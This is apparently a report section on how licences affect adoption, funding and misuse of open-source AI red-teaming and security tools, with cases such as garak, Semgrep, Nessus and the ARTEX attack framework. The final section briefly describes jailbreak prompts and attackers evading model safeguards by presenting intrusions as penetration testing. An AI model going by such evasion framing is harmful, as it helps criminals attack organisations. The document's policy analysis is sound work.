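| Applications | 2,631 / 381 | 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 1.7 | 67% / 66% |

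On average, other packages reused permissive packages about twice as often as copyleft ones. When Brewer compared medians, the difference was statistically significant for all packages together, for system components and for user interface software. It was not significant for development tools or applications, the two categories that most resemble AI scanners and harnesses. He also doubted that the overall difference, a median of one against zero, was large enough to matter.

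For development tools, median reuse is zero under both permissive and copyleft licences because at least half the packages in each group had no reuse, so comparing medians can't detect differences among the rest. But 50% of the permissive tools went unused by other packages, compared with 58% of the copyleft ones, and a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large. For applications, there is almost no gap on any measure. A permissive licence might therefore help a harness that other programs build on, such as Inspect, which Petri builds on, but might not help a scanner that people just run.

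Part of the overall gap comes from the kinds of software in each group. Permissive packages are more often development tools and system components, which other software relies on heavily, and less often finished applications. Within the four categories, the mean is 9.6 for permissive packages and 4.5 for copyleft ones. If the permissive packages had the same mix of categories as the copyleft ones, their mean would fall to 8.0, which would remove about 30% of the gap.

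A few very popular packages also pull the averages up. The copyleft group includes the most reused package in the repository, the standard C library glibc, which 1,850 other packages need. Programs written in C need a C library, whatever its licence.

Brewer also could not count reuse inside closed commercial products, whose developers should care most about the licence, because the Fedora repository contains open-source programs. The study may therefore understate the advantage of a permissive licence. Including LGPL software in the copyleft group (2,244 of its 7,263 packages) could have the same effect, since the LGPL removes one of the main obstacles to commercial use.

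### Why contributors may respond differently

A licence that attracts users may not attract people who improve the tool. Users mainly want to know what the licence allows, but contributors may also care what other people will do with their work. Lerner and Tirole describe the fear of "hijacking", in which a company adds closed code to an open project and draws its users away to the closed version. Copyleft licences guard against this, while permissive ones allow it. *What motivates free software developers to choose between copyleft and permissive licences?*, an article on opensource.com, explains that supporters of permissive terms accept free-riding to get the widest use.

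Suppose a scanner would have 1,000 users under a permissive licence and 600 under copyleft. If 1% of users contributed new attacks under the permissive licence and 3% did under copyleft, the permissive version would have 10 contributors and the copyleft version 18. The better licence would then depend on whether the project needed users or new attacks more. The copyleft version could just as easily have the lower percentage, for example if companies let their staff contribute only to permissive projects.

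Colazo and Fang (2009), in *Impact of License Choice on Open Source Software Development Activity*, found that copyleft projects had more developers, more coding activity and faster development than non-copyleft projects. They followed 62 projects from SourceForge, then a leading site for hosting open-source software, over an average of three years and interviewed ten experienced developers. They had expected copyleft to give volunteers a shared identity and a sign that the project was committed to free software. But developers were 27% more likely to leave copyleft projects, when Colazo and Fang had predicted the opposite.

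Only 18 of the 62 projects lacked a copyleft licence, and two of those had proprietary-style terms, so a few unusual projects could have shaped the comparison. *Development Success in Open Source Software Projects* (Colazo, Fang and Neufeld, 2005), an earlier conference paper that also covered 62 projects, describes its study as exploratory.

Stewart and colleagues found no significant overall link between copyleft and development activity in their 138 projects. Among projects sponsored by non-market organisations, those with restrictive licences had less development activity. A possible reason is that contributors already trust such sponsors not to take their work private, so copyleft adds restrictions without much extra reassurance. Inspect, which has many contributors, would fit that explanation. They also found that user interest led to more development activity over time, so a permissive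 licence could still attract contributors by first attracting users.

A much larger but rougher comparison found no difference. *Copyleft has no impact on project activity?!*, published in Free Software Magazine, sorted SourceForge's projects by licence when the site had more than 120,000 of them. SourceForge scored each project's activity as a percentile among all projects. The writer expected copyleft projects to score higher.

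| Licence type | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft | 47.2% | 65.6% | 83.1% |
| Open source without copyleft | 45.7% | 66.0% | 84.3% |

The two groups have nearly identical scores. The writer called this a "quick ad hoc study" and wondered whether copyleft matters only in large projects, which the site's search tool could not isolate. The score may also hide an effect, because it combined signs of use, such as visits to a project's home page, with signs of contribution, such as changes to the code. If permissive licences brought more visitors and copyleft licences brought more changes, the two effects could cancel out.

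### From correlation to AI safety tools

None of these researchers could assign licences at random, and developers choose them according to a project's audience. Lerner and Tirole examined nearly 40,000 SourceForge projects and found that software for end users, including games, tended to have restrictive licences, while software for developers, the internet or commercial operating systems was less likely to have them. A simple comparison of permissively and restrictively licensed projects is therefore partly a comparison of different kinds of software, such as programming libraries and games.

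Popularity may also influence the choice of licence. Lerner and Tirole argue that a project with strong appeal to contributors can use a permissive licence, while one with weaker appeal needs copyleft to reassure them. If they are right, permissive projects would be more popular on average even if the licence itself attracted nobody. A 2008 study by Sen, Subramaniam and Nelson, described in the opensource.com article, found that developers' beliefs affected their choice of licence more than hopes of reputation or money did. Developers with different beliefs may also run their projects differently.

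AI safety tools are even harder to compare. They differ in sponsor, quality and release date, and nearly all have permissive licences. Promptmap is the only copyleft scanner in Agent Security Index's list. If it has few users, its lack of updates explains this at least as well as the GPL does. Nobody can observe how many users Inspect or garak would have had with the same sponsor and a copyleft licence.

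The older studies also come from a time when copyleft was the norm. It covered about 80% of SourceForge projects in Free Software Magazine's count and 76% of Brewer's Fedora sample. A permissive licence set a project apart from most of its competitors then, but it no longer does so for an AI scanner. Lerner and Tirole warned that a copyleft project may struggle in a field full of permissive ones, because those projects will be reluctant to take in its code. A new GPL harness might therefore lose more users today than the older figures suggest, and choosing MIT instead would give it no advantage over its rivals.

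Projects that change their licence offer a better test, because researchers can compare the same tool before and after. Researchers also need similar tools that kept their licences, to show what would have happened without the change. Garak left the GPL, but it also gained NVIDIA's support while the use of language models was growing quickly, so any rise in its users could have come from the licence, the sponsor or that wider growth. Companies that have tightened the terms of popular tools provide cleaner comparisons, but these show the effect of taking freedoms away from existing users.

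### What stars and downloads leave out

Comparing licences also requires a sound count of users, and the figures people usually quote are poor measures. In May 2025, garak, the tool by Derczynski and colleagues, had 4,420 stars, 436 forks and 42 watchers on GitHub. Anyone with an account can star a project in one click, as a bookmark or a mark of approval, and the star stays in the total until they remove it, even if they never install the program. Watchers ask to be notified of a project's activity, and garak had about one for every hundred stars. GitHub counts any personal copy of a project as a fork, including one made to propose a small change, so 436 forks doesn't mean 436 separate projects.

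Garak, the tool by Derczynski and colleagues, had 6,938 GitHub stars by February 2026, up 57% in nine months. That is good evidence that more people had heard of it, but it doesn't show how many ran it, how often, or on which models. It also can't show that the licence caused the growth, since garak was under Apache 2.0 throughout.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they count installations by machines as well as by people. If a company's build server reinstalls a scanner each time a programmer changes the code, 50 times a day, it produces about 1,500 downloads a month from one user, who may be testing a single chatbot. A consultant who installs the scanner once and tests 40 clients' systems adds one download. A large firm may keep its own copy of the package for all its staff, so hundreds of users add only one download. Lifetime totals also include everyone who tried the tool once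 and gave up.

Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. François and colleagues cite research that found many of the tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness.

Named users are stronger evidence. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, has published an account of applying garak to language models, so anyone can check what it did. METR and Apollo Research have said publicly that they use Inspect. The founder of the company Garak told Lindberg that Fortune 500 companies use the open-source scanner widely, but named none of them and was selling a product to such companies. Named users are still a biased sample, because organisations that publish their methods are easier to find than those that test in private.

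Brewer's method of counting dependants would also work for harnesses. A researcher could count the programs in public code that load Inspect or garak, then compare those totals with the totals for similar tools under other licences. Closed products would be harder to find, although the notices that Apache 2.0 requires might reveal some.

The most useful data would be how many organisations ran a tool in the past year and which models they tested. No open-source licence requires users to report this, and a scanner that runs on the tester's own machine need not send its developer any data. Promptfoo is an exception because its default red-teaming runs pass through the company's servers, so its owner, OpenAI, is better placed than any outside researcher to study the tool's adoption.

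## Do commercial restrictions sustain a security tool or split its users?

A licence that attracts more users to a security tool may also let rivals sell the same tool. Economists call these rivals free riders because they profit from the tool's tests without sharing the cost of keeping them current. Several companies have responded by restricting what competitors may do with their software. Few AI testing tools carry such restrictions so far, so most of the evidence comes from database software and older security scanners.

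### Why a rival can charge less for the same scanner

If a scanner's owner spends $600,000 a year on new tests, and any seller spends $400 a year to serve each customer, an owner with 1,000 customers must charge each of them $1,000 a year to break even. A rival that copies the tests breaks even at $400. If the rival wins half of the customers, the owner's break-even price rises to $1,600 because the remaining 500 must cover the full cost of the tests. If the owner then stops writing tests, both products go out of date.

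The example ignores anything the rival gives back, such as bug reports or new tests, and assumes that the two sellers are equally efficient. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) explains that large cloud companies profit from other firms' software because they can add hosting, support and scale. A small owner may be unable to match that hosting, support and scale even if it pays nothing for development.

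Copyleft requires a rival to share its improvements when it distributes a modified tool, but not to help pay the owner's costs. If a company sells a modified GPL scanner, its customers get the source, and the owner can usually obtain the changes and use them. But a company can also sell an appliance, a ready-made network device, with an unmodified copy installed. It must offer the source, which is already public, so the owner gains nothing. The GPL doesn't require companies to share source if they only host the program as a service. The AGPL does require this for modified versions, but a rival that hosts the program unchanged has nothing new to release.

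Copyleft does give the owner something to sell. GitHub's *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?* describes dual licensing, in which a company releases software under an open licence that some businesses find hard to comply with, and sells those businesses the same software on commercial terms. A speaker quoted by LWN, a Linux news site, objected that only the copyright owner can do this, and that the owner needs contributors to sign agreements granting it the necessary rights. These agreements often also let the owner change the licence later, so Foster and Germonprez suggest that cautious organisations choose projects without them.

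### Nessus and OpenVAS

Nessus scans networks for known weaknesses. Like an AI scanner, it consists of an engine and a collection of tests, called plugins. Renaud Deraison had worked on it since at least 1998, and in 2002 he started a company around it, Tenable Network Security. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) reports him saying that 75,000 organisations used Nessus by October 2005.

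That month, Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but not licensed under the GPL. He complained that companies were selling or renting appliances with Nessus inside, "exploiting a loophole in the GPL", and that Tenable was therefore helping its competitors. He wrote that "virtually nobody" had helped improve the scanning engine in six years.

The GPL allowed rivals to sell Nessus, so the "loophole" was probably that they could do so without contributing anything. Deraison's second complaint concerned only the engine, so it doesn't show that outsiders contributed no tests. Engines need specialists, but more people can write a test for one weakness because it is a smaller job.

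Tenable had already restricted the tests in February 2005, when it tightened the terms for its plugins and required consultants to fax a permission form before using Nessus for clients. *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects* (Allen, 2005) quotes a message about this change from Fyodor, who wrote the network scanner Nmap. Free users of version 3 would also receive new plugins after a delay. Fyodor said Nmap would stay under the GPL, but he took the complaint about contributions seriously. He argued that volunteer projects could compete with dozens of paid developers only if hundreds or thousands of people each did a little.

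Tenable promised to keep fixing bugs in Nessus 2, which remained under the GPL. Several groups tried to fork that version, and Edge (2009), in *OpenVAS replacing Nessus in Debian*, judged OpenVAS the most successful. Its developers had the engine from the start, but many plugins were legally risky to use because they were licensed separately, so the developers had to write replacements.

OpenVAS took years to build up its collection of tests. In August 2009 Tim Brown reported on a mailing list for Debian, a version of Linux, that OpenVAS had almost all the tests from the old GPL collection and many more, including some that the current Nessus lacked. Debian's Nessus maintainer asked that month for OpenVAS to replace Nessus, partly because most Nessus plugins were no longer free software.

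Tenable does not seem to have suffered much. *OpenVAS Charts Its Own Forked Course* (2008) reports that Tenable's chief technology officer, Ron Gula, claimed Nessus was gaining more users than ever. By then, Nessus and OpenVAS had diverged so much that few changes to one would work in the other. Developers had to write many tests twice, but each scanner also had tests that the other lacked, so an organisation that ran both could find more weaknesses.

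OpenVAS, the fork that began when Nessus closed its code, also needed money and came to depend on selling tests. A part-owner of Greenbone Networks commented on Edge's article that the company was selling a professional supply of tests and contributing its own work to the project. Tenable still sells Nessus, while Greenbone develops OpenVAS, gives away one collection of tests and sells a larger one.

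### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep searches source code for patterns that often cause security flaws, using an engine and a collection of tests called rules. On 13 December 2024 the company behind it, Semgrep (2024), put the rules it maintains under a new licence that allows only internal use and excludes competing products and hosted services. Vendors had until 31 January to remove the rules from their products. The engine stayed under the LGPL, but the company moved the engine's experimental features and some of the data in its reports to the commercial version.

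More than ten competing security companies responded on 23 January 2025 by launching Opengrep, a fork of the Semgrep engine, as Kodem's *Security Rivals Unite to Launch "Opengrep" Following Semgrep Clampdown* (2025) announced. In a statement reported in The Stack's *Semgrep "rug pull" triggers fork storm*, the backers said Semgrep had locked community-written rules behind a commercial licence and removed important features from the open version, including fingerprinting, which helps users track the same finding from one scan to the next.

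Semgrep's founder, Luke O'Malley, gave a different account in InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change*. He said several companies had been redistributing the rules in breach of the existing licence, and that the change should affect only those who bundled and resold Semgrep.

Both accounts are partly right. Semgrep's announcement confirms that the new licence covers rules that outsiders contributed to its public collections, and that some features moved. But companies can still check their own code with the rules, and security consultants can still use them. The change mainly hurt vendors that sold products containing the rules.

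Those vendors were awkward defenders of open source. Martin Torp, co-founder of another security company, wrote on LinkedIn that most of the fork's sponsors had never contributed a line of code. Willem Delbare, chief executive of Aikido Security, one of the sponsors, wrote that they were pooling money and developers to "commoditize" this kind of scanning. If the scanner becomes cheap and widely available, the sponsors can compete on the products they build around it. Their motive is commercial, but they funded open code that anyone can use.

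In *One year of Opengrep*, a maintainer's report on Aikido's blog, Mostrous counted 43 releases in the first year and ten security companies using the fork in production. Full scans of large projects ran 25% to 74% faster. Three core maintainers led most of the work. Seventeen outsiders proposed 29 changes, at most about 9% of the project's 318. Mostrous attributed the low number to the engine's around 200,000 lines of OCaml, a language few programmers know. Deraison also had trouble finding outside help with an engine under the GPL.

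Both projects are still active. Opengrep can follow data from one function to another for free, a feature Semgrep reserves for paying customers. Semgrep's paid platform can also follow data across files and is free for teams of up to ten contributors, according to AppSec Santa, a site that compares security tools. Codacy, which sells code-checking software, switched to Opengrep in February 2026, and its *Semgrep to Opengrep migration* (2026) cites the licence changes.

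The split has led to duplicated work, with both teams moving their engines to a new version of OCaml and adding Windows support. Mostrous writes that Semgrep made these changes after Opengrep, so competition may have brought them sooner. It is harder to tell how many ordinary users switched. Opengrep reports 1.74 million downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a tool.

### When relicensing drives contributors away

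Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied three projects whose owners moved them from open-source to source-available licences: Elasticsearch, a search engine; Terraform, which sets up computing infrastructure; and Redis, a database. She counted the people who had made at least five changes to a project's main code, or at least ten for Elasticsearch, and identified their employers.

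| Project | Year before: owner's staff / outsiders | After: owner's staff / outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (relicensed February 2021) | 67 / 3 | 65 / 2 in the next year |
| Terraform (relicensed August 2023) | 21 / 2 | 24 / 2 in the next year |
| Redis (relicensed March 2024) | 6 / 12 | 7 / 0 in the next six months |

Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no regular outside contributors to lose when they changed licences. At Redis, 12 outsiders had made 54% of the changes. After the licence changed, all 12 stopped contributing or made fewer than five changes. Most moved to Valkey, a fork started under the Linux Foundation eight days after the licence change. In its first year, Valkey had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, and 22 of those contributors had worked on Redis, according to *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster,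 2026).

A fork can also start without the original's developers. OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, attracted 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year, none of whom had contributed to Terraform. Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service, and it created the fork OpenSearch to keep doing so. In the first year, only two of OpenSearch's nine regular contributors worked outside Amazon. By 2023–24, it had six regular contributors from outside Amazon and 40 from Amazon.

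OpenSearch reported more than 400 contributing organisations and 3,300 contributors a year after Amazon handed the project to a foundation. These totals include occasional contributors, while Foster counted only people with ten or more changes, so the two can't be compared directly. The totals do suggest wider participation than Foster's counts can show.

*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares contributor activity in Schema Registry, Kibana, MongoDB and Terraform in the year before and the year after relicensing. It sorts contributors into core, regular and occasional groups and records which ones worked for the project's owner. Overall activity stayed mostly steady or fell a little, and the owners' employees made most of the changes before and after. Some core contributors became less active, while inactive ones returned. The paper reports no mass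 departure of outside core contributors, but concludes that relicensing might stall a community's growth.

The Redis result is compatible with these four cases because outsiders can leave in large numbers only if a project has many of them. A restriction on Inspect, which has more than 240 contributors, might therefore do more damage than the same restriction on a scanner written by one company.

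The two studies cover projects from only five companies, and none of the projects is a security scanner. Elastic and HashiCorp, the owners of Elasticsearch and Terraform, appear in both. Foster deliberately chose projects with forks, which are unusual. She found only five lasting forks among about 18 projects relicensed since 2018. She could follow Redis for only six months. Counts of code changes also leave out people who report bugs, answer questions or simply use the software.

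Evidence on users is thinner. Foster later used GitHub stars and copies as a rough substitute for usage, and found that people used both the original projects and the forks. Some users had switched, especially to Valkey and OpenTofu, the two forks that began under a foundation. These counts cannot show whether total users rose or fell.

Moving from a restrictive to a permissive licence also has mixed results. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026), which identified licences in more than 100 million projects, found that activity rose after Python projects made this change but fell after projects in C-related languages did. Garak is written in Python and made the same change, but an average across such varied projects is weak evidence about one scanner.

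### Whether the restrictions paid

Companies usually restrict a project to earn more from it. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the four relicensing companies with public accounts. Revenue grew after the licence changes, but at about the same rate as before in the companies with earlier figures. MongoDB's market value rose sharply, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients included three of the four companies, warned that many other things affected the results. Nobody can observe whether growth would have slowed without the restrictions.

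Two owners later returned to open source by adding the AGPL as a licence option, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, explained that its source-available licence had "failed to be accepted by the community" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Grafana Labs (2021) had moved straight from Apache 2.0 to the AGPL, and its chief executive said it had avoided a source-available licence because it believed in open source.

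A company can also charge for convenience without changing the licence. Buoyant employs all the maintainers of Linkerd, a program that manages traffic between other programs. In February 2024 it stopped giving away ready-to-install stable versions but kept the source code open. By October, Buoyant said its recurring revenue had doubled and it had become profitable, and it used some of the money to hire maintainers. Foster and Germonprez present this as a success for the company, though users who didn't pay lost convenient access to stable releases.

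Dmitrenko (2026), in *Why Memory Components Fail*, counted new restrictive licences, features moved to paid products, abandoned open editions and similar setbacks for users in 105 data and AI tools between 2018 and May 2026. Of the 50 projects controlled by one company with venture capital, 23 (46%) had at least one setback. Of the 40 projects under foundations without a venture-backed steward, one did (2.5%). Among projects controlled by a single company, the rate was almost the same whether the starting licence was permissive (39%) or copyleft (40%).

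Dmitrenko chose well-known projects, so the percentages do not describe open source in general. Venture-backed companies may also favour the kinds of software that are easiest for cloud providers to resell. Still, the results suggest that a user worried about future restrictions should look at who controls a tool and how it makes money before its licence.

In 13 of the 29 setbacks, no licence changed. For example, Mem0, a memory tool for AI agents, removed graph database support from its open-source version in April 2026. Users could stay on the old version, do without the feature or move to the company's hosted service.

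### What an AI tool's steward could restrict

In an AI scanner, the test content usually goes out of date faster than the harness. Once an attack prompt is public, developers can train their models to resist it, and they release new models several times a year. The harness mainly needs updating when the ways of connecting to models change. A steward who wants revenue therefore has most to gain from charging for recent tests, as Tenable and Semgrep did.

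A delay can leave free users with much of the benefit. If a new attack works for 90 days before developers block it, a free collection that lags by a week still gives users 83 days with it. A Business Source License would work much less well for attack collections. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) explains that this licence bars production use without the owner's permission and becomes an open licence within four years. Four-year-old database code may still be useful, but attack prompts of that age would mostly help check that old weaknesses had not returned.

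In September 2026 the code for OpenHunterAI, an AI security tool, was available under a noncommercial licence. The licence text, reproduced in SPDX's *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0* (2019), permits use for any noncommercial purpose, expressly including use by charities, universities, public research bodies and governments. It restricts much more than resale, since a company testing a product it sells would normally need separate permission.

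| Who uses the test content | Apache 2.0 | Semgrep's rules licence | PolyForm Noncommercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or government laboratory | Yes | Yes, internally | Yes |
| Company testing its own product | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
| Paid consultant testing a client's system | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
| Rival selling a hosted scanner | Yes | No | No |

For model coverage, the second and third rows matter most. Developers can test a model before release, when few outsiders have access to it, and consultants can test private applications that universities don't see. A noncommercial licence bars both from using the tool unless they get permission. Terms like Semgrep's would stop the rival but still let the others test. They might not prevent a split, though, since Semgrep's rivals had enough at stake to pay for a fork.

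A noncommercial licence could still make sense for a small team if companies buy exceptions, as in dual licensing, and the money pays for new tests. The team would need enough paying companies to make up for the tests and users it lost, and the studies of relicensed databases give no reliable estimate of either.

### Other ways to pay for maintenance

Hosted services charge for computing power, support and ease of use. The investment firm Open Core Ventures backs a company that sells one based on NVIDIA's garak scanner. Humanbound's AI red-teaming engine can run offline or with its maker's platform, according to Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects. If all the tests are open, a larger company can host them too. A steward can prevent this by keeping its best tests on its own servers, as Promptfoo does. Outsiders then can't inspect those tests or run them independently.

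A corporate sponsor that earns its money elsewhere has less to fear from free riders. NVIDIA sells chips, so it loses little if another company sells a scanner based on garak. In Dmitrenko's sample, only one of nine projects with a corporate sponsor and no venture capital had a setback, though nine is too few for a firm conclusion. Sponsors can change their plans, and a new owner may have different ones. Puppet, a tool for managing computers, had been available for more than 20 years when its new owner, Perforce, slowed the release of code to the public. Users responded with a fork called OpenVox in January 2025. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a further problem for AI tools, which is that a sponsor may sell the models under test.

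Companies that would otherwise be free riders can share the cost of tests. If ten firms split the $600,000 in the earlier example, each pays $60,000. Opengrep's backers have similarly pooled resources for an engine. Each member still has a reason to let the others pay, and one commentator quoted by InfoQ predicted that rivalry among Opengrep's backers would eventually cause conflicts. An agreement to share only basic tests would be easier to maintain, because members could still compete on their own specialised tests.

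Governments have a different reason to fund these tools. The UK AI Security Institute wants other organisations to use Inspect, so a company that uses it without contributing still serves the institute's purpose. Public funding avoids the conflict that led Tenable and Semgrep to impose restrictions, but it depends on budgets, which is why Inspect Evals ran short of staff.

Foundations mainly protect control of a project. Linux Foundation's *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* explains that the foundation requires projects to hand over their trademarks so that no single company can control the name. In April 2025 the company Synadia tried to withdraw NATS, a messaging system, from a foundation and put it under a Business Source License. Dmitrenko reports that the foundation's charter blocked the move. But membership in the same foundation did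 not stop Buoyant from ending free stable releases of Linkerd, because Buoyant still paid all the maintainers. An AI test collection held by a foundation would likewise depend on one company unless several sources paid its maintainers.

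## Can licence terms keep safety tools from being misused?

Unlike Tenable and Semgrep, which restricted their tests to keep out competitors, some authors restrict their tools to keep out criminals. They do so because these tools are what security specialists call dual-use: anything that finds weaknesses in a program or an AI model also helps people who want to exploit them. For example, a chatbot's developer can study prompts that defeat its safeguards and repair the safeguards, but a malicious user can type in the same prompts.

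The best evidence of misuse comes from penetration-testing tools, which look for ways into computer networks rather than weaknesses in AI models. Companies hire specialists to run them with permission, and some of the tools now rely on AI models.

### The case for publishing dual-use tools

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defended openness in 2024 in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, written by two of its officials, Cable and Black. They wrote that security specialists generally agree that open tools help defenders more than attackers. They added that in many cases attackers "will get their hands on tools whether or not they are open sourced". They were discussing AI models that anyone can download, and used security tools as a precedent. François and colleagues later applied the same argument to open tools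 for AI safety.

A release is responsible only for the attacks that would not have happened without it. Suppose 100 criminal groups use a published tool. If 90 of them would have bought or built something equally good, publishing it equipped only 10 more groups. If only 40 would have done so, it equipped 60. The same reasoning applies to defenders, since some would have bought a commercial tool.

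Supporters of publication also say that it educates defenders, gives penetration testers up-to-date tools and draws newcomers into an understaffed profession. Intezer (2020), a security company, listed these benefits but wrote that very little evidence supported either side of the debate. Cable and Black reported a consensus among specialists but gave no measurements of their own.

### What attackers have done with open tools

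To supply some of the missing evidence, Intezer researcher Paul Litvak compiled data on 129 open offensive tools and looked for them in malware samples and security reports, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* explains that the team made "fingerprints" from distinctive parts of the tools' code and searched for matches in a database of millions of malware samples. The team added 29 script-based tools from security companies' existing reports.

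The users ranged from low-level malware gangs to financial crime groups and state-backed hackers. Intezer concluded that more and more attackers were relying on open-source projects for part of their software development. This is good evidence that many kinds of attackers use open tools. However, the study could not show what those attackers would have done without these tools, and it did not count the attacks that defenders prevented by using the same tools.

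In 2026 attackers began using a newer kind of tool that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in with little human help. Security agencies call these tools agentic offensive frameworks. The most prominent, ARTEX, appeared on GitHub in July or August 2026 (reports differ) as an open-source penetration-testing tool. Misuse began by August, according to an FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Criminals used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

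On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a wider pattern of attackers using frameworks built for red-teaming, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and gave typical attackers no new capability, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might not be. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

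CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says agentic offensive frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each one. By November, the agency had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

These reports support CISA's 2024 argument in the case of skilled attackers, because they already knew the techniques. The argument is weaker for unskilled attackers. The FBI found that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and those people are the least likely to have built an equivalent. Speed also matters, because a group that could already attack one bank a month does more harm if it can attack ten.

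ARTEX's author could reply that criminals had other frameworks to choose from, and the NCSC named five. That is a fair defence of any one release, but if every author relies on it, criminals end up with six free tools when they might have had none.

The balance between attackers and defenders may also have changed since 2024. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. None of these agencies has counted the break-ins that lawful use of the frameworks prevented, so their reports can't show whether publication did more harm than good.

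The evidence also applies only partly to tools that test AI models. If researchers publish a prompt that gets past a hosted chatbot's safeguards, the provider can fix the problem once for every user, whereas a published way into a common type of server leaves thousands of organisations to fix their own machines. Defenders should therefore benefit sooner from a published model test than from a published network attack, as long as the provider acts on it.

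This advantage disappears for models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair those copies. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers running ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. These models were cheap and capable, and the FBI saw few safeguards when users presented the work as penetration testing. Tools such as garak can help expose missing safeguards, but the developer still has to add them.

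### Why withdrawing a tool does not recall it

ARTEX's author, who uses the name Autumn-27, tried to stop the misuse. In October the author removed the tool from GitHub, wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", and said that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no more updates (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Other people already had copies, and several told Cox that they were still distributing the tool on GitHub in late November (Cox, 2026, *I’m not going to remove the repository*). The FBI also mentions altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

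Most of the ARTEX installations that researchers can see appeared after its author took it down. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count from The Hacker News of 8,427 control panels visible on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Other counts are much lower. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported 1,465 hosts with exposed installations in early November, and the FBI's alert reported more than 1,600. Those counts probably cover a shorter period.

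Some of these installations belong to researchers and lawful testers, and news coverage may have brought in many of the new users, so the figures don't show that the removal encouraged misuse. But the tool kept spreading after it was removed. A steward who wants to keep a tool from criminals therefore has to decide whether to release it in the first place.

### How a use-restricted licence works

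An ordinary open-source licence would not have given Autumn-27 any right to object to the attacks, because the Open Source Definition forbids limits on what people use a program for. The same is true of copyleft licences such as the GPL. *ASC-IT launches Darkmoon for private AI pentesting* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Darkmoon, one of the five other frameworks the NCSC named, was released under version 3 of the GPL in July 2026. Its maker, a start-up in Toulouse, designed it for lawful testers with sensitive clients, and it replaces addresses and passwords with placeholders before any AI model receives them. But the GPL does not restrict whose networks people use Darkmoon to attack.

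A use-restricted licence uses copyright to try to limit what people do with the software. Someone who uses it for a forbidden purpose loses permission to copy it, so the owner can sue for infringement or ask a hosting site to take down a copy.

ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, includes a short licence from 2025 that allows academic research, education and "lawful security testing with explicit authorization from the system owner". The licence forbids commercial use, malicious activity and anything illegal. Using the software counts as agreeing to the terms.

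Meta's Llama 4 licence has a use policy that prohibits creating malware, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence, so the limits also apply to the next user. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model.

These clauses work only if the owner learns of the breach, can identify the person responsible and can reach them through a court or a hosting site. Meta faced this problem in 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its use policy, which bars military uses. But the researchers already had the model on their own machines, and Meta had few practical ways to stop them.

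### Who obeys the restrictions

The threat of a copyright claim adds almost no deterrent for someone who already risks prison for breaking into a bank, particularly if the attacker is anonymous or works for a foreign government. Cable and Black made a related point about AI models, distinguishing harms that the person running a model wants from those the person wants to avoid. They expected malicious users to get round many protections, and argued that the best defence against cyberattacks was to build software without the common types of flaw.

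Lawful testers do read licences, and a badly drafted ban can exclude them. Under the 2025 licence in ScanCode's catalogue, a consultant with a client's written permission meets the condition on authorised testing. But the next clause forbids commercial use, and consultants charge for their work. The exclusion may be unintended, but a careful consultant would choose another tool.

Meta's policy creates a similar problem for people who test AI models. It forbids intentionally circumventing a model's safety measures, which researchers do when they look for jailbreaks. Meta may not want to stop someone who reports the results, but a company would have to ask its lawyers or Meta to be sure. Meshed Insights warned about this kind of delay when it argued against vague restrictions.

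Defenders of use restrictions can reply that criminals aren't the only people who misuse tools. A company with a reputation, customers and money has a lot to lose by breaking a licence, so its lawyers will probably stop a project that plainly breaks one, even if the tool's owner would never have found out. A hosting site also has a clearer reason to remove a copy of a tool when the person distributing it has broken the owner's terms.

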